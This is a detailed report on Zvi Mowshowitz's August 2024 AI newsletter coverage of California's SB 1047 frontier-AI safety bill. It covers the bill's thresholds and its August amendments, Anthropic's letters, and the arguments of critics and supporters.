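# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI Roundups of August 2024 and the Passage of California's SB 1047

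## The newsletter and the bill it was following

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, carries a long roundup of AI news every week. In August 2024 he published five of these roundups, numbered 75 to 79, and two separate posts about SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The California bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have put safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models, to prevent mass casualties and very costly disasters. The legislature had until the end of August to pass it.

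Mowshowitz openly supported the bill and was one of the people others relied on to explain it. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* pointed readers to detailed accounts of the bill, including one by Mowshowitz, and added that Mowshowitz had written a great deal more, "strongly in support".

### How the newsletter works

Each issue sorts the week's news under headings that hardly change. "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" collects practical uses of chatbots, and "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility" collects their failures. Later sections cover deepfakes, jobs and new products, followed by "The Quest for Sane Regulations", the standing section on law and policy, and, near the end, the argument over whether AI might kill everyone. *AI #27*, from the summer of 2023, has many of the same headings. When a subject outgrows its heading, Mowshowitz gives it sections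 of its own. SB 1047 got four in the issue of 1 August.

Under most headings he quotes other people, often from Twitter, and answers them. In *AI #76* he quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who was delighted with ChatGPT's new voice mode, and a commenter who found such praise cultish, then complains that "the bold claims that matter remain vague". Mowshowitz had not tried the feature. He thought it fair that OpenAI had left him out of the early test, since his newsletter had a regular section called "Openly Evil AI". The issues are very long, and a volunteer's audio version of the first one in August lasts two hours and 23 minutes.

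Mowshowitz described how he funds the blog in *AI #78*. He wrote it without pay for several years, until a few anonymous donors gave him enough money, with no conditions, to make it his full-time job. Paid subscriptions and other donations add to that. He says the donors have never tried to influence him, but readers cannot verify this because the donors are anonymous.

The seven posts of August 2024 were these:

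| Date | Post | Main matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | AI #75: Math Is Easier | Google DeepMind's mathematics result; Anthropic's July letter on SB 1047 |
| 8 August | AI #76: Six Short Stories About OpenAI | A week of OpenAI news; more argument about the bill, no change to it |
| 15 August | AI #77: A Few Upgrades | New versions of GPT-4o and Grok; first word of the August amendments |
| 20 August | Guide to SB 1047 | A reading of the whole amended bill |
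| 22 August | AI #78: Some Welcome Calm | Reactions to the amendments |
| 27 August | SB 1047: Final Takes and Also AB 3211 | Who stood for and against the final text; a second California bill, on labelling AI-generated content |
| 29 August | AI #79 | The roundup for the week of the final votes |

This report infers the dates of the weekly issues from their Thursday schedule, counting back from *AI #81*, which came out on 12 September. *AI #77* may have come out a day later than the date given here, because Mowshowitz was travelling that week and had promised only to finish before Friday's Shabbat dinner.

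### The bill's path to August

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The version history in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows five rounds of amendment in the Senate, which passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. An Assembly amendment on 5 June made the bill much narrower by adding a $100 million cost floor, and the Assembly's privacy committee reworked it again later that month. The bill passed the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 2 July, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), and then went to the Appropriations Committee.

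LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists a version of the bill for 3 July and no other until 19 August, so the July text was current when Mowshowitz's first August issue appeared. The fullest official description of the bill's contents is slightly older. It is the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June. Wiener had promised that committee to keep working on enforcement and whistleblowing, so the July text may differ from the description below on those two points.

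### Which models the bill covered

A "covered model" was one whose training used more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and required computing power costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The law firm Orrick (2024) gave the same definition on 19 July. The privacy committee estimated that 10^26 operations was roughly ten times what any existing model had used.

The $100 million cost floor meant that the law would loosen over time, whereas the earlier version would have tightened. Before June the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model that performed about as well as that much computing would have allowed in 2024. Under the amended bill, a model had to exceed both the compute threshold and the cost floor. Mowshowitz was dismayed by the change. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024) he argued that the compute threshold would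 now hardly matter, because computing gets cheaper. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, or $110 million on rented chips of an older type. At the lower price, a developer could use up to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to train a model without coming under the law. Each further fall in price would raise that limit, and better algorithms would make the models below it stronger.

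He conceded that the practical loss might be small. The leading companies would soon spend far more than $100 million on a training run, and the floor made it obvious that nobody else had anything to fear from the bill. From 2027 a new state office could change the compute threshold, but only the legislature could change the $100 million floor, apart from a yearly inflation adjustment.

Responsibility for modified models was harder to assign. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties that entailed. Below that threshold, the result was a derivative model, and the original developer remained responsible for it. The privacy committee doubted that a developer could meet this responsibility. It noted that, according to OpenAI, a model's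 behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), while GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked figures. That is a ratio of about one to 65 million, but the bill held the original developer responsible for fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the minimum training compute for a covered model. The committee's remedy was to let the new office revise the threshold later.

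The problem was most serious for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Meta was the one company likely to release such a model at this scale. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told lawmakers in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models" and rely on standards that did not exist.

### What developers would have had to do

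Everything in the bill turned on "critical harm", of which it named three main kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from a model acting autonomously, where a human who did the same would be committing a serious or violent felony.

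A catch-all clause added other harms of comparable gravity. Harm that came from information a person could find publicly anyway did not count.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol (SSP). The SSP had to name the tests the developer would run and the conditions for shutting the model down, and senior staff had to take responsibility for compliance. Most importantly, the SSP had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model, or a derivative of one, that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critics read this as a demand to prove a model safe, which nobody can do. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, agreed that literal proof was impossible. Mowshowitz answered on 1 August that accidents still sometimes happen under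 a reasonable assurance standard, and that a developer who had met it would not be liable for them. He thought the standard was somewhat stricter than reasonable care, the ordinary common-law test for negligence, but close to it in most cases.

After training a model, a developer would have to assess its risks and add safeguards against the harms the assessment identified. The developer could not release the model if it still posed an unreasonable risk. From 2028, an accredited outside auditor would also have to certify compliance before release.

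The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which alarmed people who work on open models because developers can't recall copies that others have downloaded. The privacy committee addressed this by defining an unmodified copy as a derivative and limiting the shutdown duty to derivatives the developer controlled. A developer could meet the requirement by switching off hardware and didn't need to build a kill switch into the model.

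Employees who had reasonable cause to think their company was breaking the law could tell the Attorney General, and the company could not punish them for it. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident such as the theft of a model. Developers who sold access to a covered model and operators of large computing clusters had to publish a uniform price schedule, though operators could still give discounts to public bodies and academic researchers.

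Cluster operators also had a "know your customer" duty, a term borrowed from banking. If a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record who the customer was and what the computing was for, keep the records for seven years, and be able to cut the customer off. The rule applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

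A new Frontier Model Division, governed by a five-member board, would oversee the system. It would review developers' yearly certificates of compliance, accredit auditors, advise the Attorney General and, from 2027, revise the compute thresholds. The Attorney General could ask a court to order a model halted or deleted if there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and could seek fines of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

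The bill required developers to sign some of their certificates under penalty of perjury, and opponents took this to mean that an engineer could go to prison for a mistake. Alexander called that a deep misunderstanding. Perjury requires a deliberate lie, which is hard to prove, and he signs medical leave forms on the same terms without risking jail for a wrong diagnosis. His point about the law seems right, but according to Tech Policy Press (2024), the August amendments still removed the criminal penalty, along with the Frontier Model Division and the reasonable assurance standard.

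### The limited duty exemption

By August, the bill had already lost its "limited duty exemption", and Mowshowitz was still annoyed about it. Until June, a developer could use the exemption to avoid most of the bill's requirements by giving reasonable assurance that a covered model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* explains that, in practice, a company only had to point out that its model was no stronger than others already shown to be harmless. The exemption could only reduce the number of models subject to the full rules. On 1 August, Mowshowitz wrote that lobbyists who did not understand this, or who were acting against their own interests, had got the exemption removed.

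The privacy committee's analysis supports part of this story. It quotes the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, calling the exemption a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to judge a model before training it but could not judge it without training it. The complaint was overstated, since a developer who could not claim the exemption in advance could still train the model under a safety protocol, test it and claim the exemption then. The committee nevertheless repeated the complaint as a reason to abolish the exemption.

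The committee had a second reason, which Mowshowitz leaves out. The bill treated models above a certain size as inherently risky, and the committee thought it made "little sense" to exempt some of them entirely. It wanted every developer of a covered model to do at least a basic risk assessment. The Chamber helped get a clause removed that would have spared some of its members work, but the lawmakers who removed it knew they were widening the bill.

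### Where Mowshowitz stood, and how he read

His support had grown over the year. In *On the Proposed California SB 1047* (2024), published a week after Wiener introduced the bill, he wrote that he was generally against California "trying to act like it is the federal government", even in a good cause. He also worried that the state's rules could give Congress a reason never to pass its own, while a company with enough at stake could ignore them. By August he was defending the bill against nearly all its critics. He preferred to keep the standard of reasonable assurance but was willing to accept reasonable care instead. He would be glad if the law led Meta not to train a model because the company was unwilling to pay for proper security.

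He also called the bill "remarkably unrestrictive", arguing that it required only internal testing and did not restrict release. This understated the bill's restrictions, at least in the June text, which from 2028 made an outside auditor's certificate a condition of release.

Mowshowitz's coverage stood out for a habit he abbreviates as RTFB, for "read the bill" with an expletive in the middle. He goes through the text clause by clause, quotes the parts that matter, puts them in plain words and notes what looks wrong. In February he found that the definition of a safety incident oddly left out dangerous behaviour by a model if a user had asked for it. In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, an article for the magazine *Asterisk*, he separated useful criticisms from those that misread the bill or misunderstood how law works, and proposed changes to address the useful ones.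 On 1 August he disagreed with the journalist Timothy Lee, who had argued that the bill would discourage open-weight models, but called Lee's piece the best sceptical one so far because it described what the bill actually required.

The method works well for catching false claims about what a bill contains, but less well for predicting how a court or regulator would later apply the text, which was much of what the better critics worried about. Mowshowitz is not a lawyer, as he often tells his readers. In the same issue, he assessed Anthropic's proposals for the bill and checked some of his legal reasoning with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

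## How the August amendments changed the bill

### What Anthropic asked for

In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support SB 1047 but would if the legislature amended it. The company had a stake in the outcome because it builds the kind of models the bill targeted. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, then less than a year old, was much like the SSP the bill required, and Anthropic had already applied it to two product launches.

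Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", the idea that frontier companies should have a safety plan, be honest with the public about it, and have an incentive to make it work. Its main objection was to pre-harm enforcement, meaning legal action against a developer before any critical harm has happened. Under the July text, the state could seek large penalties from a company whose plan fell short of the required standard, even if its model had hurt nobody. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew enough to set such a standard, and that a new agency that had never built a frontier model could easily require the wrong precautions. Anthropic's own leaders had spent months drafting its scaling policy, and the first launch under it still exposed many ambiguities.

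The company proposed to rely on deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish an SSP but could decide what went into it. The state could act before a catastrophe only if a developer had failed to write, publish or follow its plan, had made materially false statements about it, or had created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe did occur, a developer whose inadequate plan had contributed to the harm would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

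Anthropic defended that last part by comparing AI with laptops. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts don't blame the manufacturer, which could not realistically have prevented it. An AI developer, however, can train a model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable measures against them.

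### Mowshowitz's objection

On 1 August Mowshowitz answered that liability after the fact works worst for the largest disasters, which were the reason for the bill. A company cannot pay more than it has. A developer worth $20 billion whose model does $200 billion of damage can lose at most $20 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent that disaster than to prevent one that does $20 billion of damage. A lawsuit would also take years, and after a bad enough disaster there might be nobody left to sue. Mowshowitz therefore thought that the power to get a court order before any harm occurred belonged in the safety core.

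Mowshowitz's argument about incentives is good, but he overstated how much enforcement Anthropic wanted to remove. He wrote of a total lack of pre-harm enforcement, when Anthropic's letter had kept three grounds for it, including imminent catastrophic risk. Still, under Anthropic's proposal, if a company published a weak plan, described it honestly and followed it fully, the state could do nothing until the danger was imminent.

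He also noticed that the letter described liability in two ways. In one passage, a developer would be liable if its SSP fell short of best practice and this had contributed to the catastrophe. In another, the quality of the SSP was just one factor in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Mowshowitz feared that the first version would protect companies from lawsuits they would lose under existing law. He thought the second would mostly restate that law, though it might make companies more attentive to it.

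Mowshowitz cautioned that, according to his sources, the letter was not Anthropic's actual proposal, and the company did not need everything in it to support the bill. He advised readers to wait for the final text before judging Anthropic.

### What the committee changed

The bill came out of the Appropriations Committee on 15 August with a long list of amendments. Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) contains the final wording, which both houses passed.

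The change that ran through the whole bill was from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Developers now had to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The bill listed four things for a court to consider:

- the quality of the developer's SSP;
- how faithfully the developer had followed it;
- how it compared with the SSPs of developers of similarly powerful models;
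- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

None of these was conclusive. The comparison with other developers would pressure a company less careful than its rivals, but it would also make a weak plan look better if everyone else's was weak.

The committee also required a closer link between the developer and the harm. Earlier versions covered harm that a model had "enabled". The new text required the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. Calvin gave the example of a malicious user who makes a safe model dangerous but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. In that case, the original developer would not be responsible. Mowshowitz thought courts would probably have reached the same result without the amendment.

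A related amendment made the bill stricter. The exception for harm from publicly available information now applied only if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the information. A developer could not rely on the exception if a model had pieced together instructions for a biological weapon from obscure virology papers that only an expert could use.

Mowshowitz called the new limit on fines a huge change. The Attorney General could now seek a fine only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent risk to public safety. His short summary in the *Guide to SB 1047* overstated the limit by tying fines to critical harm. Under the final text, any death, bodily injury, property damage or theft would be enough if a violation of the act caused it.

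The Attorney General could still seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, before any harm occurred. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The state could therefore try to convince a judge to stop a dangerous release, but it could not fine the company simply for having a bad plan.

The amendments eliminated the Frontier Model Division and gave much of its work to the existing Government Operations Agency, including updating the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The agency's rules for auditors would be binding, whereas the Division could only have offered guidance. The Board of Frontier Models grew from five members to nine, with new seats for experts in AI safety, infrastructure cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.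 The final bill required an outside audit every year starting in 2026, whereas the June text had required an auditor's certificate before a model's release, starting in 2028.

The amendments dropped two irritating requirements without weakening the safety rules much. Companies would send the Attorney General a "statement of compliance" instead of a certificate signed under penalty of perjury, although existing law on false documents still applied. The amendments also removed the requirement for uniform price schedules for computing power and model access. Mowshowitz welcomed this change because the pricing rule had little to do with safety and could have interfered with the market.

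For people who modify models, the main change was a $10 million minimum, which no agency could lower. Fine-tuning a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would now make someone the developer of a new covered model only if the computing also cost more than that minimum. The same developer had to do all of that fine-tuning, so someone who made a small change to an open-weight model would not become responsible for it just because earlier users had modified it heavily.

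Finally, the amendments required developers to publish their SSPs and audit reports, which they would previously have sent to the Frontier Model Division. Developers could redact only what they needed to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information, and the Attorney General could ask for the full versions. Mowshowitz regarded this transparency as SB 1047's main addition to existing law. Outsiders could read a company's plan, point out its faults and press for a court order if the company ignored them.

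### A $200 million model

A developer might spend $200 million on computing to train a model, using more than 10^26 operations. If it violates the act and somebody is hurt as a result, the Attorney General can seek up to 10 percent of the computing cost ($20 million) for a first violation and up to 30 percent ($60 million) for a later one. Even the larger fine is only 12 percent of the bill's $500 million threshold for critical harm. The court could also award damages for the harm and punitive damages, which together would exceed the fine after a real catastrophe.

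Suppose two other companies fine-tune the model, one spending $6 million on computing and the other $12 million. The first company is below the spending threshold, so it has no duties as a developer. On Mowshowitz's reading, the original developer is responsible for that company's modified version.

The wording of the final bill makes this less certain. Its definition of a derivative model includes fine-tunes that cost more than $10 million but use too few operations to count as new covered models. It does not mention cheaper fine-tunes. Under a literal reading, the $6 million version would not be a derivative. The omission was probably a drafting mistake, since it would leave out almost all ordinary fine-tuning, but a court might have had to decide.

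The company that spends $12 million becomes responsible only if it also uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations. At Jack Clark's lower estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $12 million buys about 1.7 × 10^25, so at 2024 prices the original developer would still have been responsible. The price would have to fall to $40 million per 10^26 operations before the second company became responsible. Mowshowitz expected prices to fall below that by 2027, after which the $10 million floor would determine whether responsibility passed.

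### Did Anthropic get what it wanted?

In *AI #78*, Mowshowitz went through each request in Anthropic's letter. Of the six major ones, he counted three as met, two as mostly met and one as refused.

| Major request | Mowshowitz's verdict | What the final bill did |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow pre-harm enforcement | Mostly met | Limited fines to harm or imminent risk, but kept injunctions |
| Make the SSP a factor in judging reasonable care | Met | Made its quality one of four factors |
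| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Met | Abolished it and moved its main duties elsewhere |
| Drop uniform pricing | Met | Dropped it |
| Drop the know-your-customer rule | Refused | Kept it |
| Narrow whistleblower protection | Mostly met | Eased some duties concerning contractors |

Of nine minor requests, Mowshowitz counted five as met: looser requirements for testing procedures, a fix for a possible catch-22 over outside testing, no criminal penalties, a national security exception, and publication of redacted SSPs. He counted three as partly met, on contractors' whistleblower rights, the fine-tuning threshold, and a secure-storage alternative to deleting a model. The legislature refused the ninth, which would have extended the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days, because 72 hours matched an existing rule for cybersecurity incidents.

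Mowshowitz thought this was about as much as anyone could realistically get so late in the process, and he called on Anthropic to support the bill publicly. But some of his marks were generous. Anthropic had wanted to protect whistleblowers only when they reported false statements about an SSP or a failure to follow it, but the final bill still protected an employee who reported an unreasonable risk from any AI model, even if the employer had broken no law. In its 21 August letter to the governor, Anthropic (2024) listed the whistleblower rules among the issues the legislature had not addressed.

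The national security exception also appears to be missing from the final bill. Anthropic had asked the legislature to exclude authorised military and intelligence operations from the definition of critical harm, and to delete the catch-all for other grave harms. The final definition has no such exclusion and keeps the catch-all. The closest provision to an exception suspends the developer's duties where they would strictly conflict with a federal contract.

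### Who changed their minds

Several critics warmed to the bill. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had worried that a fixed compute threshold would eventually cover everything and that the shutdown rule might ban open-source models. Mowshowitz quoted him as saying that earlier amendments had resolved both concerns and that the new ones helped further, though Buterin did not endorse the bill. The economist Samuel Hammond, who had thought the bill went too far, now called it "very reasonable". Timothy Lee liked the changes but still wasn't convinced that California needed such a law.

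The amendments disappointed some people who worried about AI risk. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, wrote that they "broke my heart". He thought the bill had become a tool for holding companies liable after something terrible had happened, and expected rich companies to easily defeat arguments based on the reasonable care standard in court. He still supported the bill because it might make at least one company more careful. David Manheim, who works on AI risk, thought the amended bill was unlikely to reduce the danger much. Mowshowitz thought the new version was more likely to pass and did more good relative to its cost, but would do less good overall than the old one.

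In a poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), 69 percent of respondents favoured enforcement before harm, as Marcus did, and 17 percent opposed it. AIPI campaigns for stricter AI regulation, so it had an interest in the result. Few people have a settled view on when an attorney general should be able to sue an AI developer, so their answers can depend heavily on how the pollster describes the choice. The poll is better evidence that people like the idea of prevention than that they preferred the July text.

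The amendments did not win over the bill's opponents in Congress. In a letter of 19 August to the Assembly's speaker, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had made the bill clearer and more flexible, but still saw "substantial problems" with its basic design. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that there was little evidence for the risks, that the compute thresholds were arbitrary, and that preventing nuclear or biological catastrophe was a federal job. Mowshowitz agreed that a federal law would be better, but saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one. He thought compute was the best measure available for setting a threshold, and that without a threshold the law would cover every model, which Lofgren would like even less.

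### Dean Ball's case against the amended bill

The policy researcher Dean Ball had opposed SB 1047 since February and had hoped Anthropic's proposals would produce a compromise. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he explained why they had not.

Ball's basic objection was that it was too early to legislate. He asked readers to imagine a law from 1984, the year of the Macintosh, that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm people did with their machines. He was sure that such a law would have made computing worse today. Ball accepted that AI might become dangerous enough to justify something like SB 1047, and said the amended bill would then be among the lightest ways to deal with the danger. But he did not think AI was that dangerous yet, and he wanted lawmakers to respond to known facts rather than predictions. He also credited the success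 of open-source software partly to broad liability waivers, which the bill would begin to erode.

The amendments did not resolve most of his specific complaints. He thought the Frontier Model Division survived "in all but name", because official guidance tends to become a rule everyone follows, whatever its legal status. He saw the inclusion of weapons experts on the expanded board as proof that the federal government should handle the subject. Developers would also have to describe each year how their safety plans might fail, and he expected opponents of open-weight models to use these statements against them.

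A few of Ball's points don't match the bill's text. He wrote that giving precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure was itself a critical harm, and that users can trick nearly any model into providing them. Under the bill, the attack also had to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. He warned that developers might have to give classified test results to California in violation of federal law, but the bill did not apply where federal law overrode it.

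Ball's strongest complaint was about liability. He had read Anthropic's letter as saying that the quality of a developer's safety plan would largely decide whether the developer was liable, and he liked that because companies could know in advance where they stood. The same reading had alarmed Mowshowitz on 1 August because companies might escape liability they deserved. The final bill made the plan one consideration among several. Ball feared that juries would end up imposing something close to strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm however careful it has been, and that open-weight developers would suffer most.

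Ball had complained that the bill ignored trade-offs, such as safeguards that make a model less useful. Mowshowitz replied that Ball had misunderstood reasonable care. He said that weighing costs against benefits is central to the standard, and that a developer would be liable only if the harm would not have happened had it taken reasonable care. He denied that the bill singled out open models, but said a careful developer should consider any added risk from releasing a model whose safeguards anyone could remove. He suspected that Ball would have opposed almost any California bill of this kind, and he objected to Ball's closing suggestion that the bill was really about satisfying officials' egos.

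Mowshowitz was right about trade-offs, and right that reasonable care is not strict liability. His answer to Ball's worry about predictability was weaker. His own *Guide to SB 1047* explains that reasonable care ultimately means whatever judges and juries decide in a particular case. Courts have had generations to work out what it requires of drivers, but they had no comparable body of cases on publishing a frontier model's weights. A company such as Meta would have had to decide whether to release them before knowing what a jury would consider careful enough.

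## Anthropic's letter to Newsom, the votes and the veto

### What Anthropic told the governor

On 21 August 2024, six days after the Appropriations Committee amended the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. He called the new version "substantially improved" and thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain. He did not ask Newsom to sign it, and Jack Clark said publicly that the letter was not an endorsement.

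The first benefit Anthropic named was that every large developer would need an SSP and would have to be honest about it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar plans, but some companies had none, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its plan or its test results. Anthropic also liked that the bill's treatment of liability gave developers a reason to write plans that worked, since they might share the blame for foreseeable misuse and their plans would count for or against them in court. The last benefit was that companies would have to put more money into the science of reducing AI risk, where best practice hardly existed yet.

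Anthropic's remaining worries were mostly about enforcement before any harm occurred. The Government Operations Agency could write binding rules for auditors, who would check compliance with the whole act, including its open-ended duty of reasonable care. Companies did not have to adopt an auditor's recommendations, and Anthropic's best guess was that the arrangement would cause no trouble, but it found the wording ambiguous. It also thought the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions could lead to overreach. Its other complaints were about the know-your-customer rule, the short deadline for reporting incidents and the breadth of the whistleblower protections. It expected all these burdens to be manageable if the state applied the law with restraint.

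The letter ended with advice for any future law. Anthropic argued that AI's rapid progress made rules urgent, since serious misuse might be one to three years away, but also meant that detailed rules would soon be out of date. As in July, it wanted companies to choose their own precautions under strong incentives, though it thought prescriptive rules like those for aircraft and cars might make sense in two or three years. It agreed that national security was in theory a federal matter, but doubted that Congress would act in time. It also wanted lawmakers to avoid any burden that did not reduce risk, and blamed some of the opposition to SB 1047 on supporters who had neglected this until very late.

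### Halfway or three-quarters?

Mowshowitz was grateful for the letter and thought its details favoured the bill strongly enough for a full endorsement. A frontier company had told the governor that it could accept the law, which made predictions of ruin harder to believe. But he disputed Amodei's remark that the amended bill was "halfway" between the original and Anthropic's proposal. He estimated that Anthropic had got at least 75 percent of what it asked for, weighting each request by how important he thought it was.

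He did not publish how he calculated that figure, but a reader can check it against his scorecard from the week before. He had marked eight of the 15 requests as met outright (53 percent) and five as mostly or partly met. Counting each of those five as half brings the total to 10.5, or 70 percent. If the national security exception and the whistleblower request were both refused, as the final text suggests, the total falls to nine, or 60 percent.

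A plain count falls between the two claims, and which is closer depends on how much weight each change gets. Abolishing the Frontier Model Division was a large concession, and someone who cared mainly about that could reach 75 percent. Anthropic's central concern had been pre-harm enforcement, where the state kept injunctions and gained binding rules for auditors. "Halfway" is a fair description for a company that gave those items the most weight.

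Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic was asking for incompatible things, because it wanted law that could adapt quickly but distrusted every official who might adapt it. This is a good point about the auditing rules, since somebody has to update them. But he went too far when he described the company as terrified of any enforcement before harm. Anthropic had accepted some such enforcement in July, and in August it said it could manage what remained.

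He rejected the suggestion that untidy drafting had caused much of the opposition. He thought most of the opponents would have fought any bill.

### Pelosi and the House members

Eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives had written to Newsom on 15 August, the day the committee approved the amendments. They were Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Scott Peters. Mowshowitz described them as six members but listed all eight names. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), they thought it unreasonable to expect developers to control everything users do with their products, and worried that trying to do so would invade users' privacy.

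Lofgren and Eshoo gave a fuller argument in their letter of 19 August to the Assembly's speaker. They said that if California restricted the release of a dangerous open-weight model, someone could release it in another state and Californians could still download it. They preferred federal controls on the physical materials and equipment needed to make a weapon. They also expected the bill to push developers towards closed models and so entrench the biggest companies. The House Science Committee Democrats liked some parts of the bill, including the public reporting added by the August amendments and the whistleblower protections that Anthropic found too broad.

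Their point about other states is weaker than it looks. Senator Wiener told Fortune (2024) that the bill would apply to any company offering its services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. The bill would therefore cover Meta or OpenAI, though it would do little about an anonymous group that posts a modified model from abroad. Wiener gave the same answer to the prediction that AI companies would leave the state, which he called a "tired argument".

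Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Politico suggested she had a family motive, because Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's San Francisco seat. Pelosi told KQED, a San Francisco public radio station, that her opposition had nothing to do with elections.

### OpenAI and the other California bill

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a four-page letter, arguing that AI's importance to national security and American competitiveness made frontier models a matter for federal law. Mowshowitz called this one of the best real criticisms of the bill, but he was annoyed that OpenAI named no provision it wanted to change. He asked whether the company would support an identical bill in Congress, with federal agencies in place of the Californian ones. If it would not, he thought, state regulation was not its real objection.

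He then found that OpenAI was backing a different California bill. AB 3211, by Assembly member Buffy Wicks, would have required companies to mark AI-generated content as such. Mowshowitz had feared the original version, which applied to AI providers of every size and required large platforms to label every item a user posted. By late August Wicks had limited the bill to images, video and audio, and platforms would only have to scan for embedded labels and display what they found. He still thought the costs exceeded the benefits, but no longer considered the bill absurd.

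Mowshowitz offered several explanations for OpenAI's support of AB 3211. The company might hope that Newsom would sign it instead of SB 1047, or might think labelling was a good idea, which he doubted. It might also want an advantage over its rivals, because it had an unreleased system for watermarking text that was 99.9 percent effective by the company's own measure. The last explanation fits the old version of AB 3211 better than the new one, which no longer covered text.

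Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI had no real objection to state regulation of AI. This does not quite follow, because OpenAI had argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models for reasons of national security, and it could consistently leave the labelling of pictures to the states. Mowshowitz replied that AB 3211 would also have imposed California's rules on the whole country. That is a fair answer to OpenAI's complaint about a patchwork of state laws, but it does not address the argument from national security.

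AB 3211 died in the Senate when the session ended on 31 August. Senate Bill 942, a narrower bill on detecting and marking AI content, passed the Assembly 73 to 0 on 28 August, and Newsom signed it in September.

### Musk's support

Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training large models, said on 26 August that California should "probably pass" SB 1047. He said the decision was tough and would upset some people, and that he had argued for AI regulation for more than 20 years. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), suggested that Musk had left California and now wanted to hurt it. Mowshowitz pointed out that xAI was still in California and that the bill would apply to it. He had more sympathy for another critic, who asked why a man who thought AI might destroy humanity was hiring so many people to build it.

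Some people in the industry accepted the bill because they expected it to do very little. Nathan Labenz, who hosts an AI podcast, called it a prudent step that would not have a huge effect either way. The entrepreneur Mike Knoop dropped his opposition after deciding that the law would change nothing, and said he would oppose it again if it did. Mowshowitz found this attitude common and alarming. In his view, people who hold it will not accept any delay to AI progress, however large the gain in safety, so compromise with them is impossible.

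### Was the opposition dishonest?

Mowshowitz blamed much of the hostility to the bill on a "systematic well-funded disinformation campaign" by a16z and others. The firm had a financial stake because it had invested in many AI startups. It argued publicly that the law should punish people who misuse AI and not regulate model development. It also feared the bill would hurt startups that build on larger companies' open-weight models.

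In a letter to Wiener, a16z's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, argued that the bill's "arbitrary and shifting thresholds" would burden startups. He exaggerated the danger to small companies, but his argument had some basis. The final bill's spending thresholds of $100 million for training and $10 million for fine-tuning excluded nearly every startup, and no agency could lower them. However, a16z said that several of its portfolio companies had already raised enough to train a $100 million model, and an agency could change the compute threshold starting in 2027.

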